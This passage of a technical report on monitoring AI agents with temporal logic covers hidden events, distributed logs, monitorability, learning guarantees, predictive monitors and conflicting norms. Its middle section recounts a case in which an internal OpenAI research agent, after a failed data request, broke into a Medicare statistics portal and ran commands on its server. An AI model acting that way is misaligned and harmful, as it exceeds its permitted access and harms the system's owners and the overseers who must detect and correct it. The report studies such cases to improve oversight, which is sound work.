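where $\mathsf X^D$ means "$D$ steps later". $S_4$ satisfies only the weaker formula $\mathsf G\,(e\to\mathsf F\,\mathsf K\,\mathsf O\,e)$, which sets no deadline.

In $S_1$, after three normal steps, Northgate may have forwarded money at step 2, at step 3 or not at all. It cannot have done so at step 1, because the bank would then have rejected the payment at step 3. The monitor therefore cannot determine whether the event has occurred, and it reports "undecided". If the bank rejects a payment at step 4, Northgate must have forwarded money at step 2, so $\mathsf K\,\mathsf O\,e$ becomes true.

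A program can do this by keeping a list of the states the system might be in and updating it after each observation. It reports the event when the event has already happened in every state on the list. A model with 20 states has about a million possible lists, but the program only needs to store the current one.

The operator idealises the monitor by assuming that the set of possible histories is correct and that the monitor immediately draws every conclusion from its observations.

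### Ruling out histories with a model

An ordinary LTL monitor has no built-in assumptions about the world, so it allows any sequence of events. It can never establish that a hidden event has occurred, because the same visible events could have occurred without any hidden one. Any inference about a hidden event therefore requires a model that rules out some histories. In the model for $S_1$, forwarding always leads to a frozen account two steps later, and nothing else does.

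Each half of this assumption can be wrong. If the bank also freezes accounts over unpaid fees, the monitor will report forwarding that never happened, and whoever investigates the alarm will discover the mistake. If the bank overlooks some transfers, the monitor will report no violation even when money reached a sanctioned firm. No observation will contradict that report, so this mistake can last for years.

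Sometimes the observations contradict the model. In $S_1$ the bank never accepts a payment after a rejection. If the real bank does, no state fits and the list becomes empty. By the definition of $\mathsf K$, every statement then counts as known, because each one is true in all of the zero remaining histories. The monitor would report both that Northgate forwarded money and that it did not. The correctness proof in the lecture notes covers only observations that the model allows, so a real monitor should first check whether the list is empty and, if it is, report that the model is wrong.

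### Adding a sensor

A new sensor can make the two histories look different. If Northgate gave the company read access to its bank account, the monitor would observe each outgoing transfer, and even $S_2$ would become diagnosable without delay.

This assumes that the sensor works and covers every route the money could take. A sensor that reports only problems produces the same output when it is broken as when there are no problems. Regular status messages reveal some breakdowns, and a test reveals more. The company can ask a cooperative supplier to send €1 to an account that the company has marked as sanctioned for the test, then check that an alarm follows.

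Neither check would reveal that Northgate withdraws cash from the account and passes it on. The monitor would see the withdrawal but not where the money went, so the checks only move the unobserved step one stage later.

### Reports from the people affected

The company could also rely on someone outside the company to report the outcome. That person has to notice it, connect it with the agent, and get a message to someone who reads it. If any of these steps fails, the company hears nothing, just as it would if nothing had gone wrong.

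A recent case shows how long this can take. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The documents that the government tabled in parliament give these dates:

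| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | at most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff there find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

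The evidence suggests that the agent's operator could observe this outcome. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of past runs. Its email said the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through a public form, read parts of internal program files, and created and read back a small test file. The records of the run therefore almost certainly contained these actions from the start, though this is an inference from the review and the email, not from the records themselves.

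If it is right, OpenAI's observations already distinguished this run from a harmless one in June, so OpenAI "knew" about the breach, in the idealised sense of $\mathsf K$, on the day it happened. Its staff documented it up to 54 days later. The main problem in those weeks was that nobody had checked the records for this kind of event, which a better sensor would not have fixed. A monitor with a proposition for "the agent sends commands to somebody else's server", and a detector that could recognise when this happened, could have raised an alarm during the run.

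In the Australian government's case, the evidence of the breach was in someone else's records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. A safeguard that relied on the affected agency to complain might never have triggered.

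The 29 days between the internal note and the email have a different cause. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform those affected even with partial information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. This duty would shorten the delay between finding a breach and reporting it, but not the time it takes to find one.

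Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 dedicated GPUs. The search has turned up other cases. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) listed four Australian bodies whose websites or systems were involved. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

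OpenAI also said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records. If the records OpenAI reviewed contain everything the server sent back, they are good evidence of what the agent read, but they cannot show whether someone else had used the same weakness in the portal before.

### Combining the logs of several agents

Several observers may together know something that none of them knows alone. In an example adapted from Bollig's lecture notes, Northgate has accounts at two banks and can forward money through either. Whichever bank it uses detects the transfer. But if Northgate forwards nothing, neither bank can rule out a transfer, because the money might have gone through the other. With several observers who don't communicate, detecting an event and ruling it out are therefore no longer equivalent. If the banks share their records, they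 can do both.

Sharing information takes time, so an agent may have to act before the information arrives. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) introduces a logic for this situation. It works in ZipperGen, a Python framework in which several language-model agents exchange messages. An agent can base a decision only on events it has learned of from messages, directly or through other agents. The formula $@A(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ held at the latest event of agent $A$ that the deciding agent has learned of.

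Suppose the company has a second agent, Compliance, that screens suppliers. The payment agent may pay Northgate only if

$$@\mathsf{Compliance}\,(\neg\mathit{flagged}\;\mathsf S\;\mathit{cleared})$$

which means that, as far as the payment agent has heard, Compliance cleared Northgate and has not flagged it since.

In the paper's main example, one agent tests a change to a program, another checks it for security problems, and a third decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the third agent receives the result. A later test fails, but that message is still in transit when the third agent decides, so the condition for merging holds and the agent merges the change. In a combined log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a monitor reading that log would have blocked it. The third agent followed its rule on the information it had, but the faulty program was still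 merged. A company investigating a payment to a flagged supplier should likewise separate the question of whether the agent followed its rule on the information it had from the question of whether a forbidden payment was made.

Each agent stores, for every other agent, how many of that agent's events it has learned of and which parts of the formula were true at the latest one. Every message carries a copy of this table. For each agent, the receiver keeps the entry with the higher count, so a message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information. Bollig proves that the stored result always matches the definition of the formula, and a computer has checked the proof.

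In the software example, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not including the time to send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a longer formula, going from 2 agents to 32 increased the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

The wording of a condition matters when no message has arrived. If the payment agent has never heard from Compliance, $@\mathsf{Compliance}(\varphi)$ is false, so the condition above blocks the payment. The similar rule "pay unless Compliance has flagged the supplier", $\neg @\mathsf{Compliance}(\mathit{flagged})$, allows the payment. The company should therefore require a clearance rather than just the absence of a flag.

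Another mistake is to apply "since" to the wrong agent's history. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in one of six runs when Bollig asked it to write such conditions from short descriptions. Its own tests exposed the error, and all six final versions gave the expected results.

This remedy assumes that every message carries the monitoring data, that the agents record their own states correctly, and that at least one of them observed the outcome. Comparing the complete logs reveals a late message, but only after the payment has gone out. The distributed monitors in *Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (2022) keep working when an agent stops responding, although the missing agent can still affect the verdict. If Northgate hands over cash, none of the agents observes it, so combining their logs can't reveal it.

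### Forbidding a visible precursor

If the company cannot observe the outcome, it can forbid an earlier event that it can observe. Northgate cannot forward money it never received, so a rule against all payments, $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{paid}$, would prevent forwarding completely, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job.

A narrower rule might forbid payments to suppliers that are less than a year old, on the assumption that sanctioned firms mostly use new companies as fronts. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a month, and two of them end up with sanctioned firms, one through a new supplier and one through an old one. Each harmless payment that the rule blocks costs €100 in delays and complaints, and each forwarded payment costs €20,000 in fines:

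| The rule blocks | Harmless payments blocked | Forwarded payments blocked | Cost of blocking | Fines avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 998 | 2 | €99,800 | €40,000 |
| Payments to new suppliers | 49 | 1 | €4,900 | €20,000 |

In general, if a share $q$ of the blocked payments would have been forwarded, each harmless one costs $c$ and each forwarded one costs $L$, blocking pays off when $qL>(1-q)c$, or

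$$q>\frac{c}{c+L}=\frac{100}{20{,}100}\approx 0.5\%$$

Since $q$ is 2% for new suppliers and about 0.1% for the others, the company should block only the payments to new suppliers. This calculation weighs forwarding against other losses. If the law or the company's own principles forbid forwarding absolutely, a rule that lets one case a month through is not good enough.

Finding $q$ is difficult because it is the frequency of an event that the monitor cannot see. The company needs an outside source, such as audits of randomly chosen suppliers. Without one, a perfect compliance record shows only that the agent avoided the precursor. If sanctioned firms start buying old suppliers, the record stays perfect while money reaches those firms, and the company learns that its assumption was wrong only when an investigator traces a payment.

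The Medicare breach also had a visible precursor, the failed attempt to get non-public data from another institution. A rule could require the agent to stop after such an attempt until a person has reviewed it:

$$\mathsf G\,\big(\mathit{failed\_attempt}\to\mathsf X(\neg\mathit{web\_request}\;\mathsf W\;\mathit{reviewed})\big)$$

With a working detector, this rule would have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal. How much useful work the rule blocks depends on what counts as a failed attempt. If every login page and paywall counts, a research agent will spend much of its time waiting for reviews. Counting only attempts to get around access controls would almost eliminate these interruptions, but the detector would have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary request that failed. Forbidding all visits to government websites would need hardly any detection, but it would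 have kept the agent from the public statistics it needed for its task.

Pausing payments for review usually costs less than banning them. If a person can check a new supplier's owners for €20, checking all 50 payments costs €1,000, while blocking them costs €4,900. But the check prevents forwarding only if the ownership records reveal the connection, which front companies are set up to hide.

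## Rules that have no end date

An agent with standing authority has no end date, so its rules don't either. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but on day 400 a monitor has seen only 400 days. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue against treating those days as the complete trace, because the agent's behaviour continues after the observation stops. They ask how much a monitor can determine from a prefix, which is a finite beginning of a trace.

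### Bad prefixes

A finite trace $u$ is a bad prefix for a rule $\varphi$ if no continuation complies, that is, if $uw\not\models\varphi$ for every infinite $w$. It is a good prefix if every continuation complies. The verdicts "violated" and "satisfied" correspond to bad and good prefixes, and "undecided" covers the rest. This allows exact definitions of two terms from the start of the report:

- A rule is a safety property if every infinite trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix.
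- A rule is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so the agent can still comply after any finite trace.

Some rules are neither, but by a classic theorem of Alpern and Schneider, every rule is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". The strict approval rule, for example, splits into

$$\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf U\;\mathit{approved}\;=\;(\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf W\;\mathit{approved})\wedge\mathsf F\,\mathit{approved}$$

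The first part forbids paying too early, and a monitor can report a breach at the step where it happens. The second part requires that approval eventually comes, and no monitor can report a breach of it, because a manager might still approve Northgate later.

### Rules that never get a verdict

The invoice rule $\mathsf G(\mathit{invoice}\to\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid})$ is harder to monitor because it has neither good nor bad prefixes. Any finite trace $u$ can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it. If the agent makes a payment at every step after $u$, the whole trace complies. If a new invoice arrives at every step after $u$ and the agent never pays again, the trace breaks the rule. A monitor can therefore only ever report "undecided".

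Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable if, after every finite trace, some finite continuation would lead to a final verdict. Bollig sorts common formulas by this definition, and the payment rules fall into place as follows:

| Rule | Formula | Possible final verdicts | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never exceeds the limit | $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ | violated | yes |
| Somebody approves Northgate sooner or later | $\mathsf F\,\mathit{approved}$ | satisfied | yes |
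| Somebody approves Northgate, and the agent pays nothing before that | $\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf U\;\mathit{approved}$ | both | yes |
| A person reviews the agent again and again | $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{reviewed}$ | none | no |
| A person reviews the agent at step 2, or again and again | $\mathsf X\,\mathit{reviewed}\vee\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{reviewed}$ | satisfied, at step 2 only | no |

In the last row, if step 2 passes without a review, no later event can produce a verdict, so the company has no reason to keep the monitor running.

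Even a monitorable rule may never get a verdict. If an agent stays under the limit for ten years, the monitor returns "undecided" for all ten. Amjad and colleagues therefore define a stricter class of rules, for which every infinite trace gets a final verdict after finitely many steps. This class includes rules such as "the agent pays nothing in its first 100 steps", but none of the rules in the table.

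Knowledge about the system can help a monitor reach a verdict, which is why Bollig defines monitorability relative to a model of the system. Suppose the accounting software blocks all payments once the company closes its last supplier account. An invoice still unpaid at that point can never be paid, so the monitor can report a violation.

### Deadlines, finite traces and resets

Suppose that Eastbrook, an approved supplier, sends its only invoice on day 28, and that the agent's sessions end on days 30 and 60. In one case the agent pays on day 35, and in the other it never pays. The usual repairs give quite different results:

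| Repair | Paid on day 35 | Never paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecided | undecided forever |
| 30-day deadline | no alarm | alarm on day 58 |
| Finite-trace LTL at the end of each session | false alarm on day 30 | alarm on day 30 |
| Reset at the end of each session | no alarm | no alarm |

A deadline changes the rule to $\mathsf G(\mathit{invoice}\to\mathsf F_{[0,30]}\,\mathit{paid})$, "a payment follows every invoice within 30 days". This is a safety property, since a missed deadline is a bad prefix. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) monitors such rules with a countdown. An invoice starts the countdown, a payment stops it, and the machine moves to "violated" if the countdown runs out. (The published machine also accepts a response one step late, so a count for 30 days should start at 29.) The deadline makes the rule stricter, because a payment on day 70 complied with the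 original rule. But payment terms normally contain a deadline, and a rule that lets the agent put off payment indefinitely is of little use to Eastbrook.

Finite-trace LTL treats the session as a complete trace, so "eventually" means "before the session ends". This suits a task that finishes, but for continuing work it can give different rules the same meaning. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that on a finite trace, $\mathsf{GF}\,p$ ("$p$ happens again and again") and $\mathsf{FG}\,p$ ("from some point on, $p$ always holds") both mean that $p$ holds at the last step.

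A compromise called RV-LTL keeps the final verdicts but replaces "undecided" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", judging the trace as if it ended now. For Eastbrook's invoice, the verdict would be "presumably false" from day 28 to day 34 and "presumably true" once the agent has paid. Amjad and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a light that flashes on and off forever. The rule "the light is on again and again" is presumably true whenever the light is on and presumably false when it is off, even though the light is working correctly.

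Resetting is the most dangerous of these repairs because it erases the monitor's record of the open invoice and of Northgate's running total. If a session ends on day 20, the instalment on day 24 brings the new total to only €3,000, so the monitor misses the breach at €10,500. With one session a day, the agent could pay Northgate €10,000 every day, or €300,000 in 30 days, without an alarm. Under the approval rule, a reset instead causes a false alarm when a payment comes after the reset but its approval came before, as with TRAC's resets.

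The company can avoid both errors by continuing the monitor's run from one of the agent's sessions to the next. At the end of a session, the software saves what the monitor needs, such as the rewritten formula or the payments from the last 30 days, and loads it when the next session starts. Sessions that run at the same time have to share one monitor, since otherwise each would have its own €10,000 limit.

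### Learning to follow a rule from finite experience

A monitor checks one run. A company that trains an agent also wants assurance about future runs, where the infinite horizon causes a different problem.

The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner tries actions in an environment with finitely many states and fixed but unknown probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must then produce a policy (a way of choosing actions) whose chance of satisfying the rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

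Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first $H$ steps decide it for some fixed $H$. Finitary rules are exactly those that are both safety properties and "guarantee" properties, in which every compliant trace has a good prefix. The results of Amjad and colleagues imply that these are also exactly the rules for which every trace gets a final verdict.

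The proof uses two environments that look the same for a long time. In the payment example, suppose the agent has to get Northgate approved and can submit its request on form A or form B. In the first environment, each request on form A leads to permanent approval with probability $p$, and each request on form B leads to permanent rejection with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can try again. In the second environment, the effects of the two forms are swapped.

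An agent that always uses the right form succeeds with probability 1, and one that always uses the wrong form never succeeds. Until a request gets an answer, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in, so in at least one of them its chance of choosing well is at most 50%. After $N$ requests, the chance that none has had an answer is $(1-p)^N$. The learner therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$ in one of the environments, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

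$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta=5\%$, this is about 230 requests if $p$ is 1%, about 23,000 if $p$ is 0.01%, and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no number of requests chosen in advance is always enough. For any other formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues label the states of a similar pair of environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to getting the approval. They also tested published learning algorithms, which needed many more samples as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

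The theorem still applies when each invoice has a deadline. The 30-day version of the invoice rule is a safety property, but it is not finitary because "always" covers infinitely many invoices. It becomes finitary only if the company also limits how long the rule applies, for example to the agent's first 365 days, and the guarantee then covers only that period.

The theorem limits learning but not monitoring. No learner can have a PAC guarantee for $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$, but a two-state machine can monitor this rule without knowing any probabilities. The theorem also does not imply that trained agents will break their rules. It rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, and many real environments may have no rare but decisive events of this kind.

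Testing a finished agent has the same problem. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) fixes the policy and tries to certify from samples that the agent reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate assigns each state a number that must fall by some minimum amount on average at every step until the agent reaches the target. The size of the problem and the desired confidence are not enough to determine how many samples would suffice to find or check such a certificate, because a step that the agent needs may be arbitrarily rare.

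### What extra assumptions can buy

Later work gets positive results by assuming more about the environment, changing the rule, or accepting a weaker guarantee.

Akshay and colleagues can learn a certificate if they know a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every non-zero probability, though the number of samples in their proof grows exponentially with the distance to the target. The certificate was valid in all seven test environments, including three where their sufficient condition failed, so the theory is more conservative than necessary.

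*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead assumes a known recurrence time. This is the number of steps after which a run has, with high probability, entered a set of states it will never leave and visited every state in that set twice. The agent's behavior in that set is then a good guide to what it will do forever. If only $p_{\min}$ is known, a formula gives an upper bound on the recurrence time, but even for ten states, with $p_{\min}=0.1$ and an error of 10%, the bound is about 600 billion steps.

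Discounting changes a rule by giving distant events little weight. In the logic of Alur and colleagues, "always $p$" has the value $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails after $n$ steps, where $\lambda$ is a number below 1. The low weight on distant events makes these rules PAC-learnable, but it is a drawback for a permanent spending limit. With $\lambda=0.99$, an agent that first breaks the limit after 500 steps scores 0.993, almost the same as one that never breaks it.

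Average rewards treat early and late steps alike. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to use a reward machine to translate any LTL rule into an average reward, so that a learner approaches the best policy in the limit. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, do this in a single uninterrupted run, because resetting the agent after each episode does not fit rules about infinite traces. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and their method covers only rules that stay satisfied when any finite history is added at the front. That includes "the agent makes payments again and again" but excludes the spending limit, since one breach in the added history would break it.

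*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that guesses the unknown $p_{\min}$. In stage $k$, the algorithm uses $1/2^k$ as its guess, its allowed error and its allowed failure probability. Eventually the guess is low enough and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, so from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies. That stage depends on the unknown environment, so a company that stops training after a year cannot tell from the theorem whether it has reached it.

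### Predicting a breach

An "undecided" verdict gives no indication of whether a breach is likely. ProbGuard, the system by Wang and colleagues, estimates this from past runs in four steps:

1. An expert chooses true-or-false statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The program counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%. The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that none has probability zero merely because the sample did not contain it.
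3. The resulting model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model checker uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. If this probability falls below a threshold during a run, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

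| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early prevents nearly all unsafe outcomes, but also most of the useful work. The warning is a better compromise, although one outcome in seven is still unsafe.

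In tests on a driving simulator, ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 70%, at which it also flagged every safe run. A monitor that flags every safe run will also give early warning of every violation, so only the results at 30% are good evidence that ProbGuard can predict violations.

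Each model came from just 30 runs. To be 95% confident that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one, Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would not cover a poor choice of states. If the agent's behaviour depends on something the states leave out, such as an instruction from last month, the Markov assumption fails and more data will not correct the estimate.

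A payment agent's task has no end, so its safety rule must hold forever. If every state in a Markov chain with finitely many states leaves some chance of an eventual breach, the chain will eventually reach one with probability 1. The chance of staying safe forever is then zero from the first day, and the alarm never stops. The company should instead use the chance of staying safe for a fixed period. If the chance of a breach is 0.1% a month, for instance, the chance of staying safe for the next 12 months is 98.8%.

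ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and does not update the model afterwards, so its estimates depend on the future resembling those runs. A new language model, a change in prices or a different mix of suppliers can make the estimates wrong. The company can check them by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the agent goes over the limit in 10% of the cases where the model gave a 2% chance, the company needs a new model. With only one breach a year, this comparison takes many years, so the company would have to compare more frequent events, such as totals above €8,000.

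### Keeping a monitor running for years

A monitor that runs for years has to survive crashes and restarts. It should store its state in a database, not in a language model's context, particularly because language models lose track of events that are far apart. Each saved state should include the position of the last log entry the monitor processed. After a crash, the monitor loads the state and continues from the next log entry. Without the position, it might skip a payment or count one twice.

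Software updates can disable a rule without any error message. Suppose an update renames the payment tool, but the detector for *paid* still looks for the old name. *Paid* is then false at every step, and the monitor for the spending limit returns "undecided", just as it would for an agent that complies. A test payment of €1 after every update would reveal the fault. So would an alarm for a proposition that has been false for an unusually long time, such as a week without a payment at a company that pays suppliers daily.

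The rule may change too. If the company lowers the limit from €10,000 to €8,000 on a day when Northgate's total is €9,000, a monitor that just replaces the number reports a violation, although the agent made every payment under the old limit. The company could instead forbid new payments to Northgate until the total has fallen far enough to allow them. Either option is workable, but somebody has to choose one before the change takes effect.

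Changes in what a proposition means are the hardest to notice, because the formula stays the same and the detector's output may too. For example, *approved* may once have meant that a manager had checked a supplier's owners, and three years later that the supplier had filled in a form. If Northgate merges with Eastbrook, it is unclear whether Eastbrook's approval now covers both.

Two regular tests can catch different parts of this drift. The company can run the detector on a fixed set of old messages to see whether the detector has changed, for example because its provider has replaced the underlying model. It can also have people label a sample of new messages to see whether the detector still matches current usage. If the labellers now disagree about what counts as an approval, the company has to revise the labelling guide. Every verdict should be stored with the versions of the rule,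 the detector and the guide that produced it, so that an auditor who reads "no violation" from three years ago can tell what *approved* meant at the time.

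## Outcomes that are forbidden only in some contexts

Even when every proposition keeps its meaning, the same event can be a breach in one situation and a duty in another. Suppose the agent is about to pay Northgate €12,000 for pumps. The payment tool receives the same vendor number and amount in each of these situations:

| Situation | The transfer is |
|---|---|
| Nobody has approved Northgate | forbidden |
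| Nobody has approved Northgate, but the warehouse is flooding and only Northgate has pumps | permitted |
| A court has ordered the company to pay Northgate €12,000 | required |
| A manager has approved Northgate, but the government put it under sanctions yesterday | forbidden |

### Adding exceptions to the formula

The company can add a proposition for each circumstance that matters. Let *large* mean that the agent makes a payment that takes Northgate's 30-day total above €10,000, and *due* that a court order to pay Northgate is still open. The rules are then

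$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf G\,(\mathit{large}\to(\mathit{cleared}\vee\mathit{emergency}\vee\mathit{due}))\\
&\mathsf G\,(\mathit{sanctioned}\to\neg\mathit{paid})\\
&\mathsf G\,(\mathit{due}\to\mathsf F_{[0,14]}\,\mathit{paid})
\end{aligned}$$

The ban on paying sanctioned suppliers can conflict with the duty to obey the court. Suppose the sanctions begin five days after the court order, and the agent had planned to pay on the tenth day. The agent now has to break one of the two rules. If the company's lawyers decide that sanctions take precedence, the exception has to come after the arrow: $\mathsf G(\mathit{due}\to\mathsf F_{[0,14]}(\mathit{paid}\vee\mathit{sanctioned}))$. Writing "due and not sanctioned" before the arrow would not work, because that condition was true on the day the order arrived, so the 14-day deadline would still apply.

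Every new circumstance can interact with the old ones in this way. Ten true-or-false circumstances have 1,024 combinations. Most of these need no thought, but the ten circumstances form 45 pairs, and somebody has to decide which circumstance takes priority in every pair where one would forbid the outcome and the other would permit it.

Laws have the same structure. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated part of the German traffic code into LTL by negating each exception and adding it to the rule's condition. The code forbids passing on the right, except in lanes that leave or join the main road, in dense traffic, and in built-up areas unless the road is a motorway. The ban therefore applies if

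$$\neg\mathit{leaving}\wedge\neg\mathit{joining}\wedge\neg\mathit{dense}\wedge(\neg\mathit{builtup}\vee\mathit{motorway})$$

The published formula needs two brackets but has none. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the three exceptions have no effect and the formula as printed bans passing on the right on every motorway, even in a traffic jam.

A missing exception also produces a wrong verdict. Suppose Northgate sends the company €12,000 by mistake and the agent sends it back. The monitor reports a violation, and whoever checks the alarm will see that the rule needs an exception for refunds. An exception that is too broad is harder to notice because it raises no alarm. As written, *emergency* permits any payment to Northgate while the warehouse is flooding, including €12,000 for garden furniture.

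### Rules with priorities

Instead of editing old formulas, the company can rank its rules. Defeasible logic was designed for this. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) distinguishes strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible rules, which hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. For Northgate, three defeasible rules might be:

- $r_1$: a large payment to an unapproved supplier is forbidden.
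- $r_2$: a payment in an emergency is permitted.
- $r_3$: a payment to a sanctioned supplier is forbidden.

The company ranks $r_2$ above $r_1$ and $r_3$ above $r_2$. If the warehouse floods while Northgate is under sanctions, all three rules apply. The emergency rule $r_2$ defeats $r_1$, but the sanctions rule $r_3$ defeats $r_2$, so the agent is not allowed to pay. To allow refunds, the company adds one rule and ranks it above $r_1$, without changing the others.

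Someone still has to rank the rules. The German traffic code gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but it also requires drivers to merge alternately where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other because the code does not say which one is the exception. Without a ranking, a program can report the conflict but has no basis for resolving it.

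Priorities also add no expressive power when the list of propositions is fixed, because a program could work out the verdict for every combination of circumstances and write the result as an ordinary formula. They do make rules easier to write and change, which is especially useful for a company whose rules change every month. But "evidence to the contrary" includes only circumstances that appear in some rule, so the refund still counts as forbidden until somebody adds a rule for it.

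### Duties that follow a breach

Some duties apply only after the agent has broken another rule. For example, if it pays a sanctioned supplier, it may have to report the payment within ten days. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several in the Act, including some in which one organisation's breach creates a duty for another.

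Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has an operator $\mathsf{Ob}$, which means "it ought to be the case that". The statements $\mathsf{Ob}\,\neg p$ and $p$ can both be true, so the logic can describe a breach without contradiction. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, shows that a designer who writes the prohibition in LTL as $\mathsf G\,\neg p$ cannot do this. The condition "the prohibition holds and the agent has broken it" becomes $\mathsf G\,\neg p\wedge p$, which can never be true, so a duty that depends on this condition never applies.

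Standard deontic logic has a problem of its own. Let $p$ mean that the agent pays a sanctioned supplier and $r$ that it files a report:

1. The agent ought not to pay: $\mathsf{Ob}\,\neg p$.
2. It ought to be that if the agent does not pay, it files no report: $\mathsf{Ob}(\neg p\to\neg r)$.
3. If the agent does pay, it ought to file a report: $p\to\mathsf{Ob}\,r$.
4. The agent pays: $p$.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that the agent ought not to file a report, and statements 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic does not allow this conflict, yet the four statements are plainly compatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* makes the same argument with a broken promise and an apology. It discusses one solution, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, that separates ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally the agent neither pays nor reports, but once it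 is settled that the agent pays, its actual duty is to report. The article objects that "ought" means the same thing in both cases and that the duties just apply at different times. The objection suggests a simple solution for a payment agent, because the log records when the payment went out, which is when the duty to report began.

Governatori's main example is a fictional privacy act with three rules. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order. Destroying the information before looking at it compensates for an illegal collection. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. Suppose a firm collects both kinds without a court order and then destroys the personal information. The medical collection is still illegal, and the dozen or so legal professionals Governatori asked all agreed. But Governatori's LTL translation,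 which expresses "permitted" as "eventually happens", classifies the firm as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, since permission to do something does not mean that it will happen. They sort all runs into three groups with plain LTL, slightly simplified here:

| Verdict | Formula |
|---|---|
| Compliant | $\mathsf G(\mathit{order}\vee(\neg\mathit{personal}\wedge\neg\mathit{medical}))$ |
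| Compliant after a repair | $\mathsf F(\neg\mathit{order}\wedge\mathit{personal})\wedge\mathsf G((\neg\mathit{order}\wedge\mathit{personal})\to\mathsf F\,\mathit{destroyed})\wedge\mathsf G(\neg\mathit{order}\to\neg\mathit{medical})$ |
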